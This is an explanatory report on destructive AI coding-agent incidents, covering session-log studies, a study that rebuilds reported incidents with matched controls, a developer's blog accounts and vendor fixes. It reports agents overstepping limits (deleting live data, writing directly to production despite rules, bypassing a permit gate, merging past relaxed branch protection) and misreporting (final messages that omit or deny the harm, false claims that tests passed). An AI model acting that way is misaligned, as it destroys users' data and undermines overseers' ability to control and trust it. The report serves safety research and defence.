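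Session logs and pull requests also show common failures that people rarely write about, such as an agent building endless scrolling instead of pages or submitting a duplicate pull request. Another is unnecessary caution, such as code that checks data the program has already checked. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) describes a search for it in 18,922 sessions, in which language models flagged 6,078 passages. These are only candidates, since a passage counted if any one of the models flagged it, but even a small fraction of them would outnumber the published complaints.

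Baumann and colleagues also ran a security scanner on the code in SWE-chat to look for faults that developers may not have noticed. It flagged 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when an agent had written nearly all the code and 0.12 when people had written it. Some of these warnings may be false alarms, but a real weakness could stay in a product for years before an attacker found it.

Deletions of live databases, by contrast, make famous stories but hardly appear in the logs. If agents deleted a live database in one of every 100,000 sessions, a sample of 20,574 sessions would have an 81% chance of containing no case. Researchers would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Benchmark logs have the same limit. Among 16,511 commands in *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents on server maintenance, reviewers flagged only three destructive file operations, including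 the deletion of live database files. According to the paper, its counts are not a calibrated measure of risk.

Larger collections are becoming available. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 28.5 million tool calls on GitHub between May 2025 and September 2026, though nearly all of them come from one agent, Copilot. Its session records often leave out the message that started the work, so a researcher who finds a deletion may have trouble telling whether the user asked for it.

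## Testing a reported cause by rebuilding the incident

Deletions of live databases are so rare in session logs that researchers who want to observe one usually have to stage it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University (2026) staged 96 reported incidents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, turns a public report into a small simulated world and gives a current agent a similar task there. It then runs the agent in a copy of that world without the suspected cause. If the agent does the damage only when the cause is present, the result supports the report's explanation.

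### Checking the reports first

The team's searches found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Before rebuilding any of them, the team compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's own account, to avoid wasting effort on events that never happened.

| Result of the check | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 |
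| Confirmed after a correction | 76 |
| Contradicted by a better source | 2 |
| Unconfirmed | 7 |

Most of the 76 corrections concerned a number, a date or the name of a model. They don't measure how often journalists get agent stories wrong, because language models did the searching and may have introduced some of the errors.

One of the two contradicted reports came from Sweden. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the whole edited season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due on TV4 in November. Örn (2026) summarised the story for the news site Omni that morning in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*. Her text attributes the claim to Aftonbladet's sources, but the headline states as fact that an AI agent deleted the season.

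TV4's explanation changed during the day. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel at first knew nothing about an AI agent and spoke of a technical fault. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, and said that most production companies now use AI and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. At about 3 p.m. TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. According to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, TV4's own news desk had meanwhile repeated the claim about the agent.

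Later headlines contradicted each other. The ROGUE-AI paper cites Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, which opens by stating as fact that the agent deleted the edit and gives TV4's finding further down. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, is just as certain that no agent was involved. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

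The team was right to leave the case out, but nobody outside the two companies can establish what happened. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous. TV4 announced its finding within hours and, as Tom's Hardware notes, kept the details private. TV4 could have meant that a person's mistake was giving an agent access, although Priestley reports that the investigation found no AI involvement at all. Kumar and colleagues' registry could in principle include the story, since an entry requires only a source that makes the claim.

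### Accidents happen, and researchers demonstrate attacks

Of the 244 confirmed incidents, 199 were suitable for rebuilding. In these, an action the agent chose caused the harm, and repeating it would not require training a model. A real party suffered harm in 72 of the 199. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product already on sale, and the rest came from vendors' own tests and from threat reports.

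Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, whereas 88 of the 89 demonstrations had one. This is partly expected, because a security researcher usually plays the attacker and an accident that has already happened needs no demonstration. But tests built only from the demonstrated attacks would miss ordinary accidents, as the prompt-injection benchmark InjecAgent does. The 72 incidents include only published ones.

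Each of the 72 incidents was assigned one root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. The most common, in 23 incidents, was acting on the wrong target, such as the live database instead of a test copy. In 21 incidents, the agent did roughly what the user had asked but took a drastic step that a person would normally have had to confirm. The agent went beyond its task in 10 and broke an explicit instruction in only 7. Broken instructions were the most common category in Al Hasan and Biswas's list of GitHub issues, but there a deletion from the wrong database could count as both a wrong target and a broken instruction.

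### A report as a causal claim

Wang and colleagues divide the claim in a report into five parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the Replit rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the user asks for | Fix a broken search in a demo application |
| Environment | The files, tools and rules around the agent | A code repository under a code freeze |
| Hazard | The part of the environment that the report blames | Tests that use the live database |
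| Action | The agent's step that leads to the harm | Running the tests |
| Harm | The resulting damage | Lost live records |

The claim is that an agent given this task does the harm more often when the hazard is there than when it isn't. For a model *M*, the size of the effect is:

τ(*M*) = Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

The notation "do" means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard, and everything else should stay the same. Comparing real projects would not isolate the hazard's effect, because a developer who lets tests use the live database may also have worse backups and vaguer instructions. If an agent does harm in 6 of 15 sessions with the hazard and in none of 15 without it, the estimated effect is 0.4.

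The sessions without the hazard are the matched control. They keep the task and whatever makes the action attractive, so an agent can take the same step without doing harm. Without a control, a rebuild might end in harm for a reason unrelated to the report, such as a task that explicitly asks for a deletion.

Before testing any agent, the team runs two fixed scripts through each rebuild. A reckless script must cause the harm in the version with the hazard and never in the control, and a careful script must never cause it in either. Code also compares the files, tools and prompts of the two versions to find unintended differences. A language model from a different vendor then reasons through the task without carrying it out, to judge whether an ordinary approach would lead to the hazard. The builder may not add any rule, pressure or hint that is not in the report.

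A program decides whether harm occurred by inspecting the files and databases after the session. It ignores what the agent wrote, which is often unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash's closing message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. These were the agents' ordinary final messages, not answers to an accusation like Lemkin's, but a user who relied on them would often have missed the damage.

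### The Replit rebuild

The agent works inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, with no connection to the outside. Its standing instructions include a code freeze. The user then reports that the search for executives in a demo application is broken.

According to the project's README, the preview, test and production versions share one database. The test setup code deletes and recreates the executives table in that database, so an agent that fixes the search and runs `make test` to check its work wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database, so the same command does no damage.

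Agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. If "about half" were 7 of 15, a gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. This result fits Replit's fix, which was to separate the two databases.

The figure of about half combines models that behaved very differently, so it isn't the chance that any particular agent would make this mistake. GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in its six main sessions or in 60 further ones. GPT-5.6-sol did none in its three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three. So Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably accounted for nearly all of the deletions.

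The team also ran the rebuilt incident in two products that developers use, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Although the team had switched off the approval prompts, both agents stopped because of the code freeze and asked for permission. Neither wiped the records in three sessions.

The rebuild can't show whether breaking the freeze mattered, because the freeze also applies in the control. Running tests may not break a code freeze anyway, since in most projects tests change nothing. The experiment tests the role of the shared database, whereas Lemkin mainly complained that the agent had ignored his orders.

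### Five models in 108 rebuilds

The team made 108 rebuilds of the 96 incidents, because some incidents suited more than one kind of simulation. It normally ran three sessions with each of five models in every version of a rebuild. Forty-eight of the rebuilds involve no attacker.

| Model | Sessions with harm, all 108 rebuilds | Sessions with harm, 48 rebuilds without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% |
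| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% |

The models did harm in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, did harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard and in 1 of 549 without one.

Every session contained a deliberately placed hazard, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary work. Estimating how often GPT-5.6-luna damages real projects would also require knowing how often those projects contain such hazards, and the study has no figures on that. The percentages also depend on which incidents the team chose. It took the best-documented ones from each combination of setting and cause, so a rare kind of accident could count as much as a common one.

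Whether harm occurred depended much more on the situation than on the model. Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models only 2%. All five models did harm in 18 rebuilds, and none did in 51. In the other 39, including the Replit case, some models did harm and others didn't.

One rebuilt incident involved iCloud, Apple's online storage, which can move a file's contents to Apple's servers and leave an empty placeholder on the user's Mac. A user had reported that Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can organise files on a computer, copied such placeholders to a new folder and then deleted the originals. In the rebuild, Codex and Claude Code both did the same in three of three sessions. The placeholders passed the user's own check that the copies matched. GPT-5.6-luna made the same mistake in 28 of 30 repeated sessions.

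GPT-5.6-luna also did harm in all 30 repeated sessions of two other rebuilds. In one, a clean-up script reached the user's home directory. In the other, a deletion followed links into other folders, much as in the September case of the 48,000 files. But the model did no harm in any repeated session of several better-known incidents, including the Replit deletion and the one in which an agent emptied an inbox after losing the instruction to ask first. Perhaps vendors have trained newer models to avoid the famous mistakes, or perhaps the accounts of these incidents leave out the details that caused the original agent's mistake. Recognition of the incidents is unlikely to be the main reason, since three models that saw the opening of each rebuild named the right incident in only 12 of 108 attempts.

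Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, may do less harm. On 63 of the rebuilds, it did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. It also no longer made the iCloud mistake. The comparison leaves out 30 rebuilds in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 with a set-up error, so it may not hold for the full set.

### What the 89% contains

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 rebuilds. A rebuild counts as a success if at least one session ends in harm, and the 89% combines three kinds of success.

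| Outcome | Rebuilds |
|---|---|
| One of the five current models did harm in the main runs | 57 |
| Only an older or weaker model did, in the same rebuild | 23 |
| A model did harm after the team revised the rebuild | 16 |
| No model did harm | 12 |

The 57 successes in the main runs are the best evidence for the original reports, because the reported situation still leads a current agent to do harm, but their strength varies. In 32 of them, the gap between the sessions with and without the hazard was too large to be due to chance. In 23, harm was too rare to rule out chance. The other two had no control, so they show that the harm can happen but not what causes it. A cautious summary is that current models reproduced 53% of the incidents at least once, and that the statistics support the suspected cause in 30%.

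For the 51 rebuilds in which the current models had done no harm, the team then tried four older or weaker models, including Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. These models reproduced the harm in 23 of them. In one case, an agent that handled a cryptocurrency wallet had mixed up units and sent away tokens worth $441,000, and Llama-3.1-8B made the same mistake. Such a result shows that the situation can mislead at least one model, but it only weakly supports the report if the original agent ran on a much stronger model.

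Wang and colleagues' data cannot establish their conclusion that current models no longer make these mistakes. By their calculation, a model that did no harm in 15 sessions of a rebuilt incident could still do harm in about 20% of sessions. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5.6-luna in the wallet case, where it did no harm in 60 further sessions. The same calculation puts its harm rate below about 6%.

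The 16 rebuilds that succeeded after revision need the most careful interpretation. Three needed only more turns, because the harm came at the end of a long series of steps. Eight needed a product detail that the report had left out. Each of these eight successes supports the report combined with the added detail, but also shows that the report alone was not a complete explanation.

Anyone who keeps revising an experiment until harm appears is likely to find some eventually. The team limited this risk by making every change to the control as well, so a change that simply made harm more likely should have produced harm there too. It also restricted the changes to removing things that weren't in the report, allowing more turns, and restoring details the report stated. Added details that the reports had left out don't seem to fit that rule, unless they came from another source on the same incident.

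Seven of the 12 rebuilds that failed completely involved deletions or cloud services. They include cloud versions of the DataTalks.Club deletion and the Kiro case at Amazon. Reports of these events include the harmful command but little of the conversation and output before it. An agent might need Grigorev's exact request about the old Terraform folder, for example, to make the same mistake. The failed rebuild is therefore no reason to doubt the DataTalks.Club deletion, which AWS confirmed.

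### Whether the agents recognised the hazard

To find out why agents did harm, the team reran the sessions, changing one thing at a time, rather than relying on the agents' explanations. For each model, the team used the 7 to 11 rebuilds in which that model had done harm most reliably, and most of these had no attacker.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
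| A note that gives the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that gives the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| The user repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A safe method is available, but the task doesn't mention it | 67–100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |

In the Replit rebuild, the full warning says that the tests drop the production database. The neutral note is equally long but doesn't mention the danger. It tests whether an interruption alone changes the agent's behavior, and it made almost no difference.

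The results suggest that many agents had not worked out the consequences of facts they already had. GPT-5.6-sol read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of these, the agent had already read output that revealed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero. The agent did not name the danger before acting in any of the 164 sessions. Ines's agent had likewise read the production address, and a reminder of what the address meant might have stopped the deletion.

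The team also returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and had the same model choose that step again with one change to the text it was reading. At least one change made a clear difference in 118 sessions. The most common of these changes were removing the request or pressure that led to the step (63 sessions) and pointing out a hazard the agent had not noticed (53), with some sessions counted under both. The paper describes these changes as having "removed" the harm, but its rule requires only that they halve it. Warnings did not help every model equally. In 42 sessions, 37 of them by Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even a warning immediately before the step did not halve the harm.

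The experiment shows what a good warning can do once somebody knows about the hazard. The team knew where the hazards were because it had placed them. But Ines did not know that her settings file still pointed to production, so she could not have written the warning herself.

### Where a rebuild can mislead

In ROGUE-AI, language models find the reports, check them, label the causes, write the rebuilds, review one another's work and diagnose failures. A person steps in when the models can't agree or a rebuild keeps failing its checks. This keeps the cost down to $3.28 per rebuild, but a mistake shared by several models could go undetected.

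The team tested whether results depend on who rebuilds an incident by having GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. Overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old. But the old and new results matched for only 6 of the 11 incidents on whether harm occurred with the hazard and not in the control. The result for a single incident may therefore depend heavily on who builds it, which is a serious weakness when judging one particular report but less of one when studying the overall pattern.

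The reviewers rejected all 8 rebuilds with a known fault, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. Some faults still reached the final study. In four rebuilds, the agent's instructions contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that wasn't in the original report. When the team removed these sentences, the result barely changed, from harm in 27 of 59 sessions to 27 of 57. Seven of the rebuilds that reproduced the harm had no control that differed only in the hazard, so part of the apparent effect may have another cause.

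Missing facts are harder to correct. Few reports name the model, and fewer give the agent's standing instructions or the earlier conversation. The builders fill these gaps with neutral defaults, which is better than inventing a dramatic prompt, but the missing material may have caused the accident. For example, an agent may behave differently in a long session with an impatient user than in a new session that starts with a polite request.

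Three sessions per model are also very few. Suppose a model does harm in all three sessions with the hazard and in none of three control sessions. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six sessions end in harm, so chance alone would produce this split one time in 20, which does not meet the study's threshold. The team therefore has to pool models or use extra controls to get a firm result. The longer runs with GPT-5.6-luna are somewhat reassuring, because rebuilds that caused harm when run for three sessions did so again when run for 30. The rates were less stable. One rebuild, in which an agent edited a wiki without approval, went from one harmful session in three to 12 in 30.

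Even a perfect rebuild shows only that a cause is sufficient in that setting. Suppose a team rebuilt Ines's case and pointed the settings file at staging in the control. The real bookings would survive, which would support the wrong address as the cause. They would also survive if another team left the address alone and removed the yearly passes, so that every real booking had a payment. Both results would be correct, and Ines would still have to decide which fault to fix, or whether to fix both.

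The Replit rebuild also leaves the original cause uncertain. It shows that an agent can lose live records by running tests on a shared database. But the AI Incident Database's title for the event refers to "unauthorized destructive commands", which sounds more deliberate than a test run, so the original agent may have changed the database directly. The advice to use separate databases still applies, because they would probably have prevented the loss either way.

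Someone with a complete record of the original session could test the cause more directly. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a way to restore a recorded run to the moment before a chosen step, replace that step with another action and let the same agent continue. The method repeats the original action from the same point as a placebo, because an agent that starts again from there might succeed by luck. It works only if the software behaves identically every time, and its program first checks that a replay reproduces every recorded output exactly.

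## What developers and vendors change after an incident

Rebuilding an incident can show that a separate test database would have saved the data, but not whether people in a hurry will keep the two databases apart. Christopher Meiklejohn builds Zabriskie, an app for live-music fans, almost entirely with AI agents. His dated blog posts come closer to showing whether fixes hold up in practice, because they describe the failures, what he changed after them and how some of the changes failed too.

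### One project, March to June 2026

On the evening of 2 April 2026, a band was on stage while Zabriskie still listed the show as "scheduled". The background program that should have marked it as live had broken repeatedly since its launch on 21 March. Meiklejohn told Claude Code that the show was happening. The agent used a command-line tool to fetch the production database's connection details and changed the show's status directly in the database (Meiklejohn, 2026, *The Feature That Has Never Worked*).

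The project required every database change to go through a migration, a script that developers save and review with the rest of the code. This rule was in the agent's stored memory, and Meiklejohn had repeated it several times. The command destroyed no data, but that show was the only live test of the repaired program, and once the agent had changed the status by hand, nobody could tell whether the repair worked.

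When asked later, the agent said it had put urgency first, which Meiklejohn takes as support for his hypothesis that agents drop procedures when a request sounds urgent. An explanation given after the event is weak evidence, as with Lemkin's agent, and Meiklejohn never made the same request calmly for comparison. Better evidence comes from other occasions when he reported a fault in production and the agent skipped tests or review.

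Meiklejohn had already lost faith in written rules. In *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026), published six days earlier, he says that Claude's memory had prevented zero mistakes. His CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of a session, had passed 500 lines. The true number of prevented mistakes is probably higher, because users are unlikely to notice when an agent avoids a mistake by following a note.

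Meiklejohn began to require a record of every incident and a preventive measure in code. When he asked for such a measure after faults in the app's live chat on 2 April, the agent instead wrote a promise to check its queries, which he logged as another incident. By 3 April he had logged 64 incidents. In 31 of them the agent had shipped work without testing it, and in 19 it had broken a rule it could recite. He also had 56 automatic safeguards, including a hook (a script that runs before an agent's action and can block it) that stopped direct writes to the database. Meiklejohn reports that some kinds of incident became rarer but gives no figures.

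A more ambitious safeguard went badly. Each proposed code change had to pass a gate that required a "permit" file stating the change's scope and risk, plus proof of passing tests for riskier changes. According to *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026), agents skipped, broke or bypassed the gate nine times. When they did comply, one shipped a fault that left every page of the app blank during a concert. The tests had checked the page only while it was loading. Meiklejohn could not wait ten minutes for his gate to approve a repair, so he restored an earlier version directly through Railway, his hosting service. He then added a test that fails when a page crashes.

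A week later he removed the gate. It had failed four times in the last hundred automatic test runs, and each time the ordinary tests had also failed, for the same reasons (Meiklejohn, 2026, *The Tax on the Happy Path*). Every update to the main version of the code also forced agents to repeat all the tests for the changes still waiting, sometimes five or six times for one change.

None of his posts of 14, 21 and 23 April and 10 June reports another direct write to the production database, though he doesn't claim there were none. The wider failure, an agent rushing ahead despite information it already had, did recur. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a night in June when Codex was helping him clear a queue of changes, one of which he had identified as broken. GitHub's branch protection, which blocks a change until its tests pass, was temporarily relaxed, and the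 agent merged the broken change at 2:51 a.m. Another change reversed it a minute later.

In April a gate delayed the person who had to end an outage, and in June the agent got through a relaxed gate. Giving the agent its own account with tighter limits might prevent both problems, because its owner could then act in an emergency without lifting the agent's limits.

Much of the trouble on the June night came from tests for unrelated features sharing one made-up user. A change for one test broke another, and 49 of 168 test runs failed. Meiklejohn gave the affected tests their own data and added a register of the data they still share. He blames himself for overlooking the problem, since each agent had worked on one feature at a time and only he could see them all.

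### What a team can ask for and what it can enforce

Teams mostly choose from the same few remedies, each of which answers a different failure.

| Remedy | Failure it answers | Asked or enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for the agent | It doesn't know about a danger that the code doesn't reveal | Asked |
| Separate credentials for test and live systems | Work on a test copy reaches live data | Enforced by the live system |
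| Confirmation before irreversible actions | The agent takes a drastic step that nobody requested | Enforced, but only as good as the person's reading |
| Backups stored elsewhere | One command deletes the data and every copy | Enforced if the agent's credentials can't reach them |
| Tested recovery | A backup exists but nobody can restore it | Depends on people practising |

A written rule is text that the model reads along with the request. Anthropic's documentation calls CLAUDE.md "context, not enforced configuration", according to mcp.directory's *Keep CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md from lying to your agent*. But a database that rejects a password blocks the login regardless of what the model generates.

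Written prohibitions have often failed in the published cases. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, reports that its agent broke the code freeze after eleven warnings in capital letters. A Cursor user reports in *Dropping my local db, even with instructions to avoid destructive operations* that the agent reset a local database. In the ROGUE-AI rebuilds, agents did harm in at least 67% of sessions even when the user repeated the rule. All of this evidence comes from situations in which rules had failed or agents had reliably done harm, so it doesn't show how often agents obey.

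Rules can still give an agent information it couldn't otherwise have. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model*, keeps a rule if it refers to a particular past event and takes time only when the agent is about to repeat that event. One such rule forbids database triggers, which are commands that a database runs automatically when a row changes. During a failed migration, triggers had stamped each repaired row with the current time, so old posts appeared to be new. A new model couldn't learn this from the present code. Meiklejohn is confident that the next model will obey the rule, which is surprising because three weeks earlier Meiklejohn had written that CLAUDE.md entries don't work. The rule is worth keeping for the information in it, but it shouldn't be the database's only protection.

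Separate credentials have the best evidence, because no agent wiped the live records in the control version of the Replit rebuild, where tests had their own database. They also protect better than a hook that checks for a particular database command, which may miss a script that does the same thing. A read-only account would have stopped Meiklejohn's agent whichever tool it used.

Confirmation prompts rely on the user's judgment as much as on the program. Grigorev saw his agent's message about `terraform destroy` and let the command run. A better prompt would state the command's consequence. Ines might have approved "delete bookings without a payment", but she would probably have stopped if the prompt had said "delete 640 bookings from production".

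Off-site backups and tested recovery are useful because they still work when everyone has misjudged the danger, as Grigorev and Crane both did. They don't restrain the agent itself.

### What the vendors changed

Replit released separate development and production databases within days of Lemkin's loss in July 2025. The feature began as a beta for new apps, and Replit planned to extend it to all users, according to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, a summary of the company's announcement. It has since become the default. According to Replit's documentation, its agent cannot modify the production database and can read live data only through a copy. Replit creates the production database automatically when a user publishes an app whose development database contains data.

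Some older apps took longer to protect. Users with the older kind of development database have to turn on the separate database themselves when they publish. Some copied apps still shared a database with the originals until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss. An agent's work can still affect live data when a user publishes an app, because Replit then applies changes to the database's structure. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the last safeguard again depends on the user reading the prompt.

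Railway already delayed the deletion of volumes when PocketOS lost its data, and Abdelwahab describes the code for this in a post from no later than February 2026. The delay lasted 48 hours but did not cover requests through the API, and antjanlaban had already lost a volume through such a request. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces the same delay for API deletions, applied by default. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of a volume's backups as well.

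He also writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is fair for the deletion of a whole volume, but the 48-hour delay doesn't help someone like docrocket-mad, who lost data to a command inside a working database. The company promised only to review how it presents the choice of access for tokens. According to Railway's documentation, a newer, narrower limit stops AI agents from running the command that deletes files on a volume. Crane's agent did not use that command, so the delay would have helped him more.

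Less is documented about what Cursor and Anthropic changed. When Railway restored the data, Tom's Hardware noted that neither company had made a similar statement. That was only days after the deletion, and either company may have changed its product later. Cursor already advertised protection against destructive commands, but it did not stop the deletion, according to an AI Incident Database report. Claude Code users can block commands with hooks, but Meiklejohn, who does this, had to set up his own.

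Prisma, which makes a tool that connects programs to databases, acted earlier than most. Prisma (2025) announced on 27 August that its software recognises several coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, and asks for explicit confirmation before a forced database reset. A year later, the company removed the reset command from version 8, although an agent could still write its own. Prisma promotes that version with the claim that agents "keep wiping production databases", so it has an interest in making the problem sound common.

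### Why similar deletions keep happening

Lemkin lost his database in July 2025. Grigorev lost his in late February 2026 and described the loss in March, and Crane lost his in April. Prisma cites a Claude Code issue tracker report of an agent that responded to a warning about a database's structure by deleting 87 tables. In September, a script deleted 48,000 files.

Some of the victims were new to this work, but inexperience explains at most part of what happened. Abdelwahab writes that many Railway customers now arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience than the engineers the company designed its service for. SaaStr admits that it never imagined the preview and the live app would use the same database. Grigorev, however, teaches Terraform, and Meiklejohn had seen triggers cause trouble at three companies before his agent added them to Zabriskie.

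Lessons also tend not to spread to other products, or even to other engineers at the same company. Replit's separate databases did not protect Grigorev, who was using AWS, and Railway's delay did not cover every way of deleting the same volume. Within a company, each engineer's agent may store its own corrections. In *A skill that mostly exists so I can read the rest of…* (mabl, 2026), an engineer at the software company mabl complains that Claude's memory collects useful warnings about the code but is private to each engineer by default. The engineer wrote a tool that finds entries worth sharing and proposes adding them to the team's rules.

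Other people know the remedy but find it tiresome. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit user accepts the reasons for separate databases but calls them "a little annoying" and asks how to go back. Another user suggests pointing the live app at the development database, which would restore the setup Lemkin had when he lost his data. Grigorev combined his two sites to save five or ten dollars a month. Reluctance to use safeguards isn't necessarily laziness, though, since Meiklejohn's permit gate took a lot of time and caught nothing new.

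A handful of well-known deletions can't show whether each session has become safer, because growing use could produce the same series of reports even if it had. The details of the cases are more informative than their number. At Replit in July 2025, and again at PocketOS nine months later, work on a test system could reach live data. Grigorev and Crane both used a provider that deleted backups along with the database. The best explanation for these repeats is that each vendor fixed the problem in its own product after it had affected one of its own customers.

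Many engineers see nothing new in these incidents. One person in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum thought customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". This view has good support. Separate test systems, limited access and tested backups would have prevented or greatly reduced all three famous losses, and antjanlaban, who didn't mention an agent, lost a volume to the same kind of request.

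Abdelwahab argues that agents add risk because they act faster than people, work from an interpretation of the task that can drift, and often keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. Tired people also make mistakes worse, but few employees would take a token from an unrelated file during a routine task, as Crane's agent did. Agents also remove occasions when experienced people would have applied old lessons. Meiklejohn says he would have rejected a trigger in any colleague's design, but he missed his agent's triggers because he was watching new features appear. Although the remedies are old, agents make it riskier to postpone them.

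### Kim and Yegge's field guide

Most developers will encounter these remedies as general advice. *Vibe Coding Failure Patterns and Solutions* (Kim and Yegge, 2025), a guide that accompanies a book on vibe coding, describes twelve failure patterns and sorts them by whether they develop over minutes, days or weeks. For each, it gives the severity, symptoms, an immediate response and a way to prevent it.

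The entry on agents that falsely claim that tests passed is the most useful, because it addresses a well-documented failure and its advice takes little effort to follow. The advice is for developers to run the tests themselves, ask to see the output and never save work to the project on the agent's word alone.

Other entries are harder to judge because the guide includes no cases or frequencies. For example, it recommends clearing the model's context when it is half full but gives no evidence for that threshold. No pattern covers live databases or credentials, which were central to the losses at Replit and PocketOS. The nearest entry covers deleted code repositories and suggests searching git's reflog, a record of earlier versions. The reflog can help recover committed work, but not files that git never stored. In September, the script also destroyed most of the git history. The guide also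 requires manual approval before an agent deletes a branch, but doesn't explain how to enforce this.

Its emergency procedure rightly starts with stopping every agent and making a backup before any repair. But the next step is to try the simplest solution first, and on 2 April the simplest way to make Zabriskie show the concert as live was the direct write to production. Kim and Yegge give better advice on excessive approval requirements, which they treat as a failure in their own right. They recommend automatic security checks and a faster route for low-risk changes.

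### A short form for reports

A brief report can be useful if it separates what the author observed from what they concluded. Like a blameless postmortem, this form has no field for blame. Its entries describe the direct write of 2 April, based on Meiklejohn's account.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Find out why the app lists a show as "scheduled" while the band is on stage; the user says it is happening now |
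| Versions | Claude Code; version and model not given |
| Permissions | The agent could fetch the production database's connection details and write to it; a stored rule required migrations; whether anyone approved the command is not given |
| Commands | `UPDATE shows SET status = 'live' WHERE id = 83`, through the database program `psql` |
| Expected result | A repair to the background program, which would then mark the show as live |
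| Actual result | The agent marked the show as live by hand, which removed the chance to test the repair |
| Recovery | No data to restore; the background program failed three more times that night |
| Inferred | Urgency made the agent break the rule; this rests on its later answer and on similar episodes |

The missing details are worth recording because other developers, if they knew the model's name, could try the same request on a test copy with and without the urgent wording.

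A reader of somebody else's report can ask:

- Did the author see the command run, or work it out afterwards? Grigorev did not notice his agent replacing the state file.
- Does the explanation of the agent's motive come from the agent?
- Was the broken safeguard a written request or a limit that the system should have enforced? If it was a limit, the product may have a bug.
- Would the same command have done the same damage if a person had typed it? If so, changing the permissions will help more than changing the model.
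- Has the outcome changed since publication? Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover its data, whereas Railway reports a complete recovery.
- Does the author have customers to reassure or a product to sell?
- Could an agent in the reader's own project reach the same kind of token, live database or backup today?
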